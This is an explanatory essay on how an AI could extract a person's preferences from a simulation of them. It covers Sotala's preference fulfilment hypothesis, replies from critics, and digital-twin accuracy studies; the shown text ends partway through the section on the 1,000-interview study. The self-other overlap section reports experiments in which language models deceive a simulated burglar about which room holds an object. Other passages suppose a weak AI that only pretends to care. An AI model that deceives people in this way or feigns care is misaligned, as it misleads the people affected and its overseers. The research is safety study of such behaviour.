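# Obtaining a person's preferences from a simulation of them

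## The question and the terms it needs

An AI system that can predict a person well can consult its predictions when the person is not around to ask. Some writers on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, hope to use this by having a system learn to simulate people and then act on what the simulated people want. The system then needs a rule for deriving a person's preferences from a simulation of them. There are several candidate rules, and they can give different results for the same person.

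Suppose an assistant has handled a woman's correspondence for years and can predict every reply she would write. She goes walking in the mountains, out of reach for ten days, and on the second day her brother writes to ask for a loan. The assistant can predict that she would say yes and then spend the next month complaining about the loan to a friend. Her weekly grocery order is also due, and the food should be there when she gets home. The assistant could reply yes for her and place her usual order, but her old messages may not show whether she would want it to, however well it has learned from them.

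This assistant is idealised, but researchers are building its parts. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) presents language models that write the user's side of a conversation instead of the assistant's, and reports that they match real human behaviour better than an assistant model told to role-play a user. Those models simulate users in general, while work on "digital twins" aims to replicate specific people. *TwinVoice* (2025), a benchmark for digital twins, notes that earlier research often stopped at imitating style. A system that imitated only the woman's style could write her brother a convincing yes without any grounds for thinking she would lend him the money.

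### Prediction, preference and motivation

The case conflates the ability to predict what the woman will do, knowledge of what she wants, and motivation to bring it about. A system can have any one of these without the others.

Software that learns from a person's behaviour commonly predicts what they will do without knowing what they want. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who has ChatGPT complete their homework. A system that repeats existing behaviour will keep doing the homework, although the user needs to learn the subject. The paper takes up a criticism by Kleinberg and colleagues, who call it an "inversion problem" when a system models what people do but not the mental state behind it.

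Their remedy is to have a language model guess at motives. It groups observations of someone's computer use, proposes a motive for each group, then repeats the process on the proposed motives. The same observation can suggest different motives depending on what else the person has done. Someone who juggles administrative tasks looks overcommitted if she has also volunteered for extra service in her lab, but looks like she is procrastinating if she has left urgent work unfinished. On a scale from −3 to 3, raters scored these inferences higher than an existing method's for depth (1.17 against −0.37) but lower for accuracy (1.30 against 1.72). Zhao and colleagues do not regard the lower accuracy score as a sacrifice. They then watched 12 people's computer use for at least four days each and let an agent use the inferences to propose actions for them. The participants rated its proposals as better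 at meeting their underlying needs and equally useful in the moment. The trial was small, but it gives some evidence that guessing at motives serves a user better than repetition does.

Knowing what someone wants does not by itself motivate anyone to provide it. Several readers made this point in comments on Kaj Sotala's 2023 LessWrong post *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis*, which proposes that an AI able to simulate people already has most of what it needs to care about what they want. One reader mentioned sociopaths and another narcissists, who may read others well and not care. The post itself gives the milder example of a servant who hates his master but must still simulate the master's wishes to avoid punishment. He will presumably keep serving those wishes for as long as the threat of punishment is credible.

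A person can also care about someone without knowing what they would want. Sotala grants that people often predict this wrongly. For example, an aunt may care a great deal and still knit a jumper that nobody will wear.

### From a person to an action

A *simulation* of a person is any model that predicts what that person would say, choose or feel. This includes the rough picture someone has of a colleague when deciding not to email them on a Friday evening, and it would include a full emulation of the colleague's brain, if anyone could make one.

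A *preference* is a person's ranking of one outcome or action above another. Behaviour may express it badly, as when a poor chess player wants to win but plays losing moves. To allow for this, the forum post *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* generalises the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which one treats something as an agent with beliefs and desires and predicts that it will do what a rational agent with them ought to do. The post's "preference stance" still attributes preferences to the agent but does not assume that it pursues them rationally. Dropping that assumption creates most of the difficulty in inferring preferences from behaviour, because a losing move could now come from someone who wants to win or from someone who wants to lose.

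A *utility function* *u* gives each outcome a number, so that *u*(A) > *u*(B) exactly when the person prefers A to B. The sizes of the numbers matter when the assistant has to gamble on the woman's behalf. Suppose she prefers the fast train home to the slow one, and the slow one to the night bus. The assistant can book the slow train now, or wait for a seat on the fast one and risk being left with the bus. Her ranking alone does not settle the choice. If the fast train has a utility of 10, the slow one 7 and the bus 0, and waiting has a 60 per cent chance of success, then waiting has an average utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, and the assistant should book the slow train. If the slow train's utility were only 5, the assistant should wait. A utility function can represent only consistent preferences. If she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no numbers fit, because *u*(A) would have to be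 larger than itself.

A *preference specification* is a statement of what a person wants that is definite enough for an AI to act on. For an AI filling in a grocery order, "no tobacco" is definite enough, but "she cares about her health" is too vague. A complete utility function would also be a preference specification, but most tasks need much less.

The *extraction step* is the rule that takes a simulation of a person as input and returns a preference specification. With it the chain is complete:

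person → simulation → extraction step → preference specification → action

If *S* is the simulation and *E* the extraction step, the specification is *E*(*S*), and the assistant takes whichever available action ranks highest under *E*(*S*). Each step can fail. *S* may be wrong about the woman. *E* may produce the wrong result from a simulation that is right about her. The action may satisfy a specification that left something out, as when an assistant with the goal "spend less on tobacco" switches her to a cheaper brand. The arrow into "action" also depends on the system's motivation, since a system could compute *E*(*S*) perfectly and do nothing with it, or use it to sell her things.

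### Yonatan's question

A reader named Yonatan raised the question about the extraction step in this form, in a comment under Sotala's post. He asked how one gets a person's preferences out of a prediction of that person, and called this the "part-hiding-complexity". He suggested that the AI might simulate a negotiation with the person and see how it came out, or simulate asking the person and then do whatever they answered. He added that he did not know whether Sotala endorsed a specific rule, or even thought the question was important.

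Sotala defines preference fulfilment as a drive that "simulates the preferences of other people" and finds the thought of their satisfaction rewarding. This wording treats preferences as a direct output of the simulation, so it leaves out how they are derived, which must happen before the drive has anything to reward. His simplest example also hides this gap. A friend likes vanilla ice cream, so one wants the friend to get vanilla. Presumably the friend also asks for vanilla, buys it and enjoys it, so any reasonable rule for deriving preferences from the simulation would give the same result.

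Sotala replied, "Maybe something like that, I'm not sure of the specifics". He then asked whether his response to Steven Byrnes, a researcher who had raised objections in the same thread, helped.

It helps mostly with Byrnes's related question of how anyone would install such a drive in an AI. Sotala answered that he did not expect programmers to write it by hand. He thought a system that trains on predicting people, and on acting in ways it predicts will please them, might develop the drive in a similar way to how language models developed a sophisticated grasp of language from large amounts of training text. He wrote that he did not know which design and which reward would do this, and that he meant the post as a suggestion about where to look.

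Applied to Yonatan's question, this means letting training find the extraction step, which may be possible. But the developer still picks a rule for extraction, perhaps without meaning to, because choosing a training signal requires deciding when a person counts as pleased. On the day of the loan, the woman's brother is grateful and she feels generous, but she is annoyed for the following month. A developer who measures her approval that day gets a system that lends the money, while one who measures it at the end of the month may get a system that makes an excuse.

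### One smoker and several instructions

Now suppose the woman smokes. She has said that she wants to quit, but she buys a pack most Tuesdays. The simulation correctly predicts that she would say at breakfast that she is done with cigarettes, then buy some when she passes the shop at six. Should the grocery order include a pack?

An assistant that copies the woman's predicted behaviour orders the cigarettes. An assistant that asks a simulation of her and obeys the answer gets a no if it simulates her at breakfast and quite possibly a yes if it simulates her at six, so this rule must specify a time of day. A simulated negotiation might end in a compromise of ten cigarettes instead of twenty, though it is unclear who the other party would be. The forum post *Alignment: "Do what I would have wanted you to do"* proposes giving a language model the goal of doing what a chosen person, "having considered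 this carefully for a while, would have wanted". That probably means ordering no cigarettes and perhaps some nicotine patches, unless she concludes on reflection that she likes smoking and would rather stop feeling guilty about it.

None of these assistants has a better simulation than the others. They differ only in *E*, and they fill the same basket differently.

Philosophers have names for some of the things these rules pick out. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024) separates revealed preferences, the choices people make among the options they notice, from considered preferences, the choices they would make with adequate information, more options and enough self-control. The smoker's pack on Tuesday is a revealed preference, and quitting is plausibly her considered one. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values,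 and Alignment*, argues that an AI aligned with someone's instructions differs significantly from one aligned with their intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests or values. The smoker's instruction might be "the usual order", which includes cigarettes, but she has an interest in healthy lungs whatever she thinks about smoking.

One could side with the considered preference and treat the purchase as a lapse. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) shows that a program can do something similar. Its model allows for false beliefs and strong temptations, and infers preferences, beliefs and biases together from an agent's moves in a simple grid world. The program can identify temptations only because its designers included temptation in the model. Human judges who saw the same moves drew similar conclusions, but this agreement shows only that the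 program's inferences match people's interpretations, not that those interpretations are right.

The smoker's Tuesdays also fit a second explanation, in which she mildly dislikes the idea of quitting, says otherwise to please her friends, and gets exactly what she wants from the shop. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) argues that behaviour results from both preferences and failed attempts to satisfy them, so behaviour alone does not reveal the preferences. It also warns that people often don't state what they really want, which makes her announcement at breakfast weaker evidence that she wants to quit. The ambiguity can matter less in practice. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) acknowledges that different beliefs about a user's preferences can predict exactly the same choices, but it reports recovering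 the preferences well enough in its experiments and credits the mathematical form it assumed for them.

Researchers have built simulations of smokers, and one study shows how they handle the extraction step in practice. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins* (Han, Devkota and colleagues, 2026) used data from 301 smokers aged 18 to 30, each of whom had rated ten messages of the kind a quitting app sends. The researchers gave language models a participant's profile and seven of that person's ratings, and had the models predict the other three. The best of these digital twins predicted the exact rating on a five-point scale 45 to 49 per cent of the time, depending on the question, and the broad direction 66 to 75 per cent of the time. Methods without the personal history reached at most 39 per cent on exact ratings.

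Every participant still smoked on at least some days, and all were trying to quit or planned to start trying within a month, so they were in the same position as the woman with the grocery order. The twins predict how helpful a participant would find a message about quitting, not whether an app should be helping that participant quit. The parent study had already settled that question by recruiting people on their stated intention to quit and giving that intention priority over their purchases. This is a sensible extraction step for a quitting service, and people chose it before anyone ran a simulation.

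## The preference fulfilment hypothesis

Even with a perfect specification of what the walker in the mountains wants, her assistant would need a motive to act on it. In *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis*, Sotala proposes that people who care about someone are already simulating that person, and that caring, which could supply the motive, is a small addition to the simulation.

### From carrying a table to caring

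Sotala starts with ordinary cooperation. Two people who carry a table across a room usually pick up sensible ends without discussing it, because each can predict what would suit the other. He draws on virtual bargaining, the theory that people coordinate by doing what they would agree to if they stopped to negotiate. A shopper knows not to undress and dance in the aisle because she can predict that people would stare and might call the police. Sotala thinks people run simulations like these in almost every social situation. The simulations can include absent people, so someone whose parents shamed him for a habit may still feel their disapproval when he is alone.

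None of this requires affection. A servant who hates his master can still carry the table with him, though the servant will take the longer path.

Sotala then illustrates the drive with a friend who collects ball-jointed dolls, which don't interest him. When he hears that she has a new one, he imagines her enjoying it and feels happy. If she lost interest in dolls, he would want to know so that he could please her better. He therefore thinks the drive is probably "corrigible", which in alignment means open to correction. He could simulate his friend without caring about her. The drive adds one component to the simulation, which makes her simulated satisfaction rewarding to him.

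In symbols, let *u* be a utility function that represents *E*(*S*), the preferences extracted from the simulation, and let *R* be everything else that rewards the system. A system without the drive takes the action *a* with the highest *R*(*a*). A system with the drive takes the action with the highest

*R*(*a*) + *w* × *u*(*a*)

where *u*(*a*) is the utility of the action's outcome and *w* is a positive weight. Almost all the complexity is in *u*, which takes a model of a human being to compute, while *w* is a single number. Developers need good models of people anyway, to build systems that follow instructions as the user meant them. Sotala infers that progress in capabilities might deliver most of the progress that alignment needs. He would also drop *R*, except perhaps for some curiosity to help the system learn. People are often untrustworthy because fear and envy compete with their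 kindness, and he sees no need to give an AI those.

The same reasoning applies to other values of *w*, however. A system that understands what people want will ignore it if *w* is zero, and will prefer that they not get it if *w* is negative. The ability to simulate people therefore also provides most of what a system needs to be spiteful, so the hypothesis is incomplete without a reason to expect *w* to be positive.

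### Infants, dogs and dancing

Sotala's reason is that the drive seems to come easily to living things. Infants show some desire to work out what others want and provide it. Animals learn faster once they realise someone is training them and start guessing what the trainer wants. Adults enjoy coordinating without words, as in dancing, and will hold a door for a stranger in a city they never expect to visit again. He concludes that the drive is simple and that a weak form of it is active in most social situations unless fear or some other feeling blocks it.

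The evidence is suggestive at best. People may like dancing for the music or the exercise. One reader objected that a drive can be common in animals without being simple, since evolution had a very long time to build it. Another reader estimated that if only 1 per cent of the human genome concerned the brain's wiring, that would still be about 10 megabytes of instructions before any learning.

Byrnes noticed that the infants are also evidence against part of the hypothesis. If a baby can have the drive while understanding almost nothing about the world, the drive does not depend on simulating people well, so a more capable AI is not obviously closer to having it.

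One possible response, from Sotala's answer to another reader, is that understanding and caring develop together. A newborn becomes attached to its caregivers with barely any concept of what they are, and the concept improves as the child grows. An AI might similarly start with a crude label for "my human", supplied by face and voice recognition, and learn to predict that person in more and more detail. Sotala said he did not know how the AI would get from modelling the person to wanting to fulfil their preferences, but guessed that it could be rewarded for finding actions the person seems to approve of.

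The reader replied that a simpler goal, maximising the number of human-like entities expressing intense approval, would earn the same reward. Sotala agreed that this was a danger but pointed out that humans do somehow come to care about each other's happiness. So some mechanism must prevent the failure in humans, and the question is whether training an AI would reproduce that mechanism.

### Soares's case against natural niceness

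Sotala wrote partly in response to *Niceness is unnatural* (2022), in which the alignment researcher Nate Soares argues that training an AI among other agents, and rewarding it for playing nicely, is unlikely to make it nice. Kindness spread among humans because kind ancestors had more children, presumably by forming alliances more easily. Soares points out that an agent could get the same benefit in other ways, such as by building a reputation for honesty, making its thinking easy for others to read, or merging with its potential allies.

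Human kindness also has many settings, such as how far someone adopts another person's goals, how long their patience lasts and which kinds of cheating they notice. Soares expects that a very different mind would have different settings, and that people would not recognise the result as niceness.

Sotala agrees that evolutionary history shaped the complicated rules by which people switch between love, envy, fear and submission. He claims only that the motive those rules switch on and off is simple. But the rules also limit whose preferences people want to fulfil. Someone who wants his friends to get what they want does not usually want the same for a burglar. An AI with the motive and none of the rules might try to satisfy everyone it can simulate, so its designers would need to supply replacement rules.

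Soares's point about architecture is harder to dismiss. He finds it plausible that people model each other with the same machinery they use to model themselves, which would explain why imagining someone else's pain can hurt. An AI might have nothing that corresponds to human emotions, and might represent human pain in a format unrelated to whatever functions as pain in the AI itself. It could then predict a person's pain perfectly without being moved by it.

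Sotala replies that language models already simulate people fairly well despite being built very differently from humans. He adds that some autistic people understand others better than neurotypical people do, because they had to build explicit models instead of relying on intuition. These examples support the claim that accurate simulation does not require a shared architecture, but they do not show that an AI would care about what it simulates, which is the part Soares doubted.

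Soares also expects kindness to get "shredded under reflection". Suppose an AI's niceness operates only when a smiling person is in front of its camera. Once it notices that it treats distant people differently, it could extend the niceness to them or discard it. Small differences in how it resolves such conflicts could greatly change what it does. In the comments under his own post, Sotala replied to a similar worry from Soares that the worry assumes developers have patched good behaviour onto a system with other motives. A system whose only motive is to fulfil people's preferences has no rival motive to favour. It would still find conflicts among those preferences, and would have to settle them.

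### Byrnes on the extra component

Byrnes's main objection was that Sotala's argument works equally well for any good thing an AI can understand, so understanding gives preference fulfilment no special advantage. For example, an advanced AI that is familiar with humans will also have a clear concept of "not killing everyone". One could just as well propose a small extra component that makes the AI value that concept, and conclude that progress in capabilities is progress in alignment. Byrnes called the extra component "the rub". He asked how exactly it works, and whether anyone should trust it in unfamiliar situations under optimisation pressure, when a system searches hard for whatever scores best.

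Sotala thought developers would have to find a specific concept like "not killing everyone" inside a trained network, or design the training to give it extra weight, whereas simulating others' preferences has a shorter and more natural description, which training might find without help. He also feared that a system would have an incentive to get round a value added on top of its other motives, and that strengthening one value in isolation could have strange results. For example, an AI that cares enormously about not killing people might decide that letting them die also counts as killing, and stop them from doing anything dangerous.

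Byrnes was not convinced that the comparison favoured preference fulfilment. He described a method that would suit either goal about equally well. An AI trained on human language will learn the phrase "human flourishing", so developers could find the internal activity associated with it and attach a strong positive value to that activity. He compared this to a person hearing their idol say that the moon is wonderful. The person might then gaze at the moon more, collect moon trading cards and strongly oppose anyone who planned to blow it up. He found it hard to predict what an AI that felt this way about human flourishing would do, but thought there was a decent chance that he would approve.

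Preference fulfilment in particular requires someone to identify which of the system's internal states are empathetic simulations. The walker's assistant might represent the woman herself, her brother, the villain in a novel she is reading and a fraudster who has written to her. Each of these simulated people has wants, and nothing in the network marks which of them the assistant should please. Sotala again answered that training might produce a suitable representation. Byrnes replied that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, almost certainly had such representations to a much larger extent than toddlers do, and that knowing they exist somewhere in a giant network is not enough to work out which reward function to use.

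The component must also handle difficult cases as a human would. One of Byrnes's examples was distinguishing an unpleasant experience that someone will later be glad of from brainwashing, which also leaves its victim approving. He also asked what the system should do when the person is drunk, and what it should count as human. Sotala had written in his post that people sometimes override a young child's wishes because they expect the child's future self to be grateful. He thinks many such judgements depend on culture and have no objective answer.

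He later suggested to another reader that if there are no right answers, the AI can't really get them wrong, and that people might be happy with whichever outcome they got. This does little to address brainwashing, because a successfully brainwashed person is also happy with the outcome.

### One representation for self and other

Readers mentioned sociopaths and narcissists, who seem to show that *w* can be zero in a mind that simulates others well. One reader thought this would be the normal case for an AI, because simulating someone perfectly does not require any reward for their happiness. But another suggested that minds could get a positive *w* automatically through *neural reuse*, in which a mind uses the same representation for itself and for others. If imagining a friend's papercut activates much of what imagining one's own does, and this feels bad, a mind that acts on such feelings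 has a reason to protect the friend.

The researcher Beren Millidge gives the fullest version in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023). The brain has a few built-in rewards and meets an enormous variety of situations, so it must learn to predict how rewarding a new situation will be. Let *z* be the brain's internal description of a situation and *V*(*z*) the reward it predicts. Eating chocolate oneself and watching a friend eat it share many features, so their descriptions lie close together. If *V* changes smoothly from one description to the next, then

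*V*(*z*<sub>friend</sub>) ≈ *V*(*z*<sub>self</sub>)

and even a mind with purely selfish built-in rewards will take some pleasure in the friend's chocolate. To avoid the overlap altogether, the brain would need two copies of every concept, one for itself and one for others, which Millidge reckons would take at least twice the storage and twice the data.

His account implies that empathy increases with similarity, and he cites large studies in which people empathised more with their own group and with species closer to their own. He also cites experiments in which rats would not pull a lever for food if this gave another rat a painful shock. These results fit his account, but they would also fit an evolved mechanism that favours kin and companions.

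Millidge distinguishes this effect from the ability to simulate minds, which he expects any good enough predictor to have and does not consider a form of caring. For example, AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans perfectly to maximise its reward, would fully model a person's distress and use the model to exploit them. Human psychopaths often have blunted emotions generally, take pathological risks and learn poorly from punishment, so he suspects a wider fault in how their brains learn to predict reward and does not accept that they are otherwise normal people who lack empathy. If he is right, psychopaths are weaker evidence than Sotala's readers supposed that caring is a separate part which a mind can easily do without, though AIXI still supports that claim.

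### Why training might remove the overlap

Byrnes objects that the shared pleasure is a prediction error, and learning corrects prediction errors. Suppose that watching a friend eat chocolate produces a predicted reward of 0.6. No chocolate arrives, so the actual reward is 0 and the error is −0.6. If each occasion removes a tenth of the remaining error, the prediction falls to about 0.21 after ten occasions and to almost nothing after fifty. The prediction for eating chocolate oneself can stay high, because the brain can easily tell the two situations apart.

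Byrnes develops this in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) by comparing tofu and feta. They look alike and are both eaten with a fork, but liking tofu doesn't make anyone like feta once they have tasted it. A child who has only eaten tofu may feel positively about feta until the first bite. Similarly, Byrnes allows that a baby who likes hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else get one. He thinks this reward disappears, though he grants that the overlap in meaning lasts, so an adult who thinks about a friend eating tofu still uses the same concept of tofu as he does for his own dinner.

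Adults do feel empathy, so something must protect it. The reader who proposed neural reuse thought empathy survives because it is useful. Shared representations need less mental bookkeeping, predict other people well in typical cases and let a mind apply what it learns about itself to others. People learn to suppress empathy when they need to keep their feelings separate from someone else's, and they may come to value it for its own sake. *Why Does Empathy Have an Off-Switch?* gives a similar account, in which models of other people's emotions write to the "same memory address" as one's own, and this has lasted because it is also game-theoretically advantageous.

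Byrnes replied with the example of a man who loves the film *Alien* and wants it to terrify him on the eighth viewing. His brain has learned that nothing in the film threatens him, and wanting to be scared does not undo that learning. Valuing one's own empathy might likewise fail to preserve it. The argument from usefulness has another gap. Better prediction is a reason to keep the shared concept, but training can keep the concept while removing the reward.

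A commenter on Byrnes's post offered another explanation. Children depend on the people around them, so those people's wellbeing predicts their own, and being nice continues to benefit them in almost every environment they meet later. Byrnes replied that he stopped treating driving as forbidden once he was old enough to drive, and asked why concern for his parents should outlast his financial dependence on them. If the commenter is right, an AI's concern for people would last as long as it needed them.

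Millidge partly conceded the point when Byrnes raised the chocolate example. He thought that training does remove a good deal of empathy, since people become less sensitive to things they see often. Where empathy survives, he suggested, the brain detects the signal and turns it into real reward, perhaps after checking whether the other person is a friend or an enemy. This is close to Byrnes's view. Both now hold that the overlap provides a signal and another mechanism makes it matter, so the explanation again needs the extra component.

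### Byrnes's alternative

Byrnes has since tried to identify that mechanism in humans. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) he divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem, which starts out more or less random and learns during life, and a Steering Subsystem in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which holds the innate drives. The puzzle is how the Steering Subsystem's genetically fixed circuits could respond to something as abstract as a friend's good news, which only the Learning Subsystem can represent.

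His answer in *Social drives 1* (2025) starts with the example of a spider. Evolution can build a detector for a large spider in view, but not for the knowledge that one is behind the sofa. If the brain generalised only in predicting reward, closing one's eyes would bring relief, and the brain would learn that unseen spiders are harmless. Byrnes proposes that it also generalises before the reward signal, so that just thinking of the spider produces a real punishment. The prediction of punishment is then correct, so learning doesn't change it. He thinks a similar arrangement lets people feel real pleasure at a distant friend's happiness.

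He attributes this pleasure to a single hypothesised circuit, whose output depends on whether we see the other person as a friend or an enemy and whether that person is thinking about us.

| | The other person's attention is elsewhere | The other person is thinking about oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: wanting them to be happy | Approval Reward: wanting them to like and admire one |
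| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: wanting them to suffer | Provocation Reward: wanting to pick a fight |

If this is right, the same mechanism produces both compassion and spite, depending on one setting, so the problem with the sign of *w* arises again.

Sympathy Reward also falls short of what Sotala wants because it responds to how someone seems to feel, whereas preference fulfilment is supposed to respond to what that person wants. Byrnes notes that sympathy gives people some motive to put an unhappy person into an "experience machine" (a device that supplies pleasant illusions) against their stated wishes, or to slip antidepressants into their drink. Sympathy can also misfire, because thinking about a suffering friend is painful, and people can end their own pain by helping, by looking away or by deciding that the friend is not really a person. A helper who assumes that others share their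 tastes may also push them into situations that only the helper would enjoy.

In Byrnes's account, Approval Reward usually prevents the worst of this because people also want their friends to think well of them, and few would want a friend to find out about the antidepressants. An AI built with only the sympathetic part of human nature could therefore focus on the smoker's mood and largely ignore her plan to quit.

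### Self-other overlap in language models

Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, tried to create overlap deliberately by training language models to process statements about themselves and statements about others more similarly. They were inspired by neuroscience findings that extraordinary altruists show more overlap between self and other in a brain region involved in empathy, and that people with psychopathic traits show less overlap in response to pain.

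The researchers wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in the person concerned. In one, the model has the goal of stealing an item and must suggest a room to itself. In the other, Bob has the goal and the model must suggest a room to Bob. They ran both prompts, recorded the activations *A* at one layer of the network and adjusted the model to reduce the loss

*D* = mean of (*A*<sub>self</sub> − *A*<sub>other</sub>)²

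The loss contained no reward for honesty and no term to preserve the model's other abilities.

In the main test, the model is in a house with "burglar Bob". The model wants to steal an expensive object that Bob also wants, and Bob asks it which room to look in. The researchers counted it as deception if the model sent him to the room with the cheap object. They trained each of three models five times and tested each trained version on 250 variations. "Treasure Hunt" and "Escape Room" are different stories that offer a similar chance to mislead Bob.

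| Measure, before → after training | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 27B | CalmeRys 78B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, main test | 73.6% → 17.3% | 100% → 9.4% | 100% → 2.7% |
| Deception, Treasure Hunt | 100% → 99.7% | 100% → 0% | 99.6% → 0% |
| Deception, Escape Room | 98.8% → 59.2% | 98.8% → 6.6% | 100% → 0.5% |
| General ability (MT-Bench score) | 7.26 → 7.3 | 8.81 → 8.40 | 8.96 → 8.5 |
| Knowing where Bob thinks an object is | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 95.2% |

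Asking the models to be honest barely changed anything. Mistral's rate fell from 73.6 to 73.2 per cent, and the other two stayed at 100 per cent. The training worked far better and reduced their general ability only slightly. The last row of the table suggests that the models could still distinguish Bob's beliefs from their own, which matters for the theory. The results are uneven, though, and Mistral still deceived Bob almost every time in Treasure Hunt.

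Carauleanu and colleagues also worked with simple simulated agents. One agent knows which of two landmarks is the goal. A second agent cannot tell them apart, follows the first agent, and gets trapped if it reaches the fake landmark. The researchers trained one version of the first agent with a reward for luring the second to the fake landmark, and report that overlap training significantly reduced deception here too.

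The language-model experiments show that a developer can change a specific behaviour by making two internal representations more alike. They are much weaker evidence about whether a model cares about others. A model asked to direct itself to the loot would presumably name the right room, so a model that treats Bob as it treats itself would tell him the truth even if it had no concern for what he wants. The training prompts also closely resemble the main test, with the same Bob, theft and choice of rooms. The tests were run straight after training, so they do not test Byrnes's worry that later learning would remove the overlap wherever deception is useful.

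In a forum discussion of the work, its co-author Mike Vaiana rejected a charge of bad methodology, saying that the paper was meant to establish whether the training can remove deception under its experimental conditions, and did not claim to beat other methods. He also argued that if the activations for honest answers to oneself come to dominate, that is in some sense the desired result. This is a fair defence of a first experiment. But all these figures come from the method's inventors, who tested models from 2024 or earlier, and the starting rates depend on the set-up. A workshop version of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* reports that Mistral's deception rate fell from 95.2 to 15.9 per cent, a starting rate more than 20 points higher than in the other version. A better test would be for independent researchers to replicate the result on newer models, then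 train those models further in a way that rewards deception.

### Whose preferences, and what happens with power

Bob's case also raises the question of whose preferences an AI should fulfil. Helping him find the loot fulfils his preferences but not those of the house's owners. The walker's assistant has a milder version of the problem, since it can simulate her brother as well as her, and he wants the loan.

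Sotala thinks an AI might anchor to one person or group, perhaps as young children do to their caregivers, and have no concern for anyone else. It could then impose that person's or group's values on the world, however malevolent or indifferent to others those values were. He suggests this could reverse a common view in AI safety that whether AI kills everyone matters far more than which country builds it first. If it turns out to be fairly easy to make an AI that does not want to kill everyone, then whose values it adopts matters a great deal. One reader objected that this is premature, because nobody knows how to align an AI with even one person's preferences.

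An AI might also make the opposite error and care about too many things. A reader argued that "existing humans" is harder to specify than "agents" in general, so an AI might conclude on reflection that insects' preferences matter as much as people's. Sotala thought the kind of simulation behind the drive naturally picks out humans and animals that actually exist. The reader answered that very altruistic people have neglected those around them for the sake of future generations, dead ancestors or gods. On Millidge's account of empathy, an AI might also care more about other AI systems than about people, if concern follows similarity.

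Another reader compared the situation to human sympathy for cats. People like cats but also feel for mice, so with better technology they might give cats convincing artificial mice, or alter cats so that they no longer enjoyed hunting. An AI that cared about people and about something else might make similar compromises on humanity's behalf.

One reader expected the drive to break down in very powerful systems, because people simulate and please others partly to get things from them. Sotala replied that power corrupts people by triggering drives that evolved to exploit it, and that developers need not build those drives into an AI. A third participant thought power could corrupt people without any special drives, since bosses, security guards and angry drivers behave badly when they face no consequences. On this view, people who have really come to care about others will still care when they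 gain power, while those who were only pretending will stop pretending.

A developer who watches a weak AI may be unable to tell whether it has learned to care or only to pretend, since it would behave well either way. Several goals can also look like kindness in a weak system. With enough power, a system with one of these goals would change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. Sotala finds some hope in imagining that the kindest and wisest person one knows became a superintelligence, without any urge to exploit others. He thinks it at least plausible that such a person would stay kind. He has no strong reason to think training would automatically produce this kindness in an AI, and hopes that people will work on it.

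### The open steps

A working system would still need the following:

1. An accurate simulation of the particular person, which stays accurate in situations they have never faced.
2. An extraction step that turns the simulation into preferences. Sympathy for how the smoker feels at six o'clock and respect for what she said at breakfast lead to different shopping.
3. A rule for conflict and change, to cover a person whose wishes contradict each other, or whose wishes the AI could itself alter.
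4. A choice of whose preferences count, and by how much, when the system can simulate the woman, her brother and a burglar equally well.
5. A motive that survives training and greater power. It has to withstand the learning that corrects other mistaken predictions of reward, and to last after the system no longer needs anyone's approval.

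## How accurately current systems simulate an individual

To test a simulation of a person, researchers usually put the same questions to both and compare the answers. This tests only the simulation *S*, not the extraction step. Since 2024, several groups have run such tests on a thousand or more people at once. Language models match a good share of each person's answers, but much of this success comes from predicting how people in general answer. They are far worse at predicting how a person's answers differ from other people's.

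### Building a stand-in

The most common method is to put information about the person into a model's prompt and tell the model to answer questions as that person would, without changing the model itself. The information may be an interview transcript, a set of survey answers or things the person has written. Researchers can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on people's recorded answers or choices. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) calls every digital twin a "lossy representation", because no set of inputs captures a whole person, and requires only that a twin be close enough to be useful.

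The walker's assistant would rely on her past writing, in the form of years of letters. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, tested this kind of evidence with Facebook posts. They gave four models a user's posts, had each model fill in a 60-question personality test as that user, and compared the scores with the user's own. Having the posts did not consistently make the models' answers more accurate, and adding more posts did not reliably reduce the error. The models often gave scores near the middle of the scale to users whose own scores were very high or very low.

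When the models were given a person's actual personality scores instead of the posts, GPT-4 was the best at turning the scores into matching answers, especially for extraversion and neuroticism. All four models are old by 2026 standards, and private letters probably reveal more than Facebook posts do. Still, a large amount of someone's writing may contain little about the question being asked.

### A thousand interviews

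An interviewer can ask about things that a person's writing leaves out. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, recruited 1,052 Americans and had an AI interview each of them for about two hours. The AI followed a script that sociologists had written for another project, and chose its own follow-up questions. The script covers people's life stories and their views on current issues. The participants then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour. They also took a personality test, played economic games for money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

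To simulate a participant, the researchers put the whole transcript into a language model's prompt and asked it the same questions. These "generative agents" gave the same answer as the participant to 68.85 per cent of the survey questions, where random guessing would have matched 27 per cent. The participants themselves repeated only 81.25 per cent of their answers after two weeks. *Normalised accuracy* compares the two figures:

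normalised accuracy = share of the person's answers the model matches ÷ share of their own answers the person repeats

With rounded figures, this is 69 ÷ 81, or about 85 per cent. The adjustment is sensible because a model should not be marked down for missing an answer that the person might change within a fortnight.

The interviews made the agents more accurate. Agents that had only a participant's age, gender, race and political ideology reached a normalised accuracy of 71 per cent, and agents that had a paragraph the participant had written about themselves reached 70 per cent. Agents that had a random 20 per cent of each interview transcript still reached 79 per cent. Agents that had bullet-point summaries instead of the transcripts reached 83 per cent, so most of the benefit came from what people said rather than how they said it.

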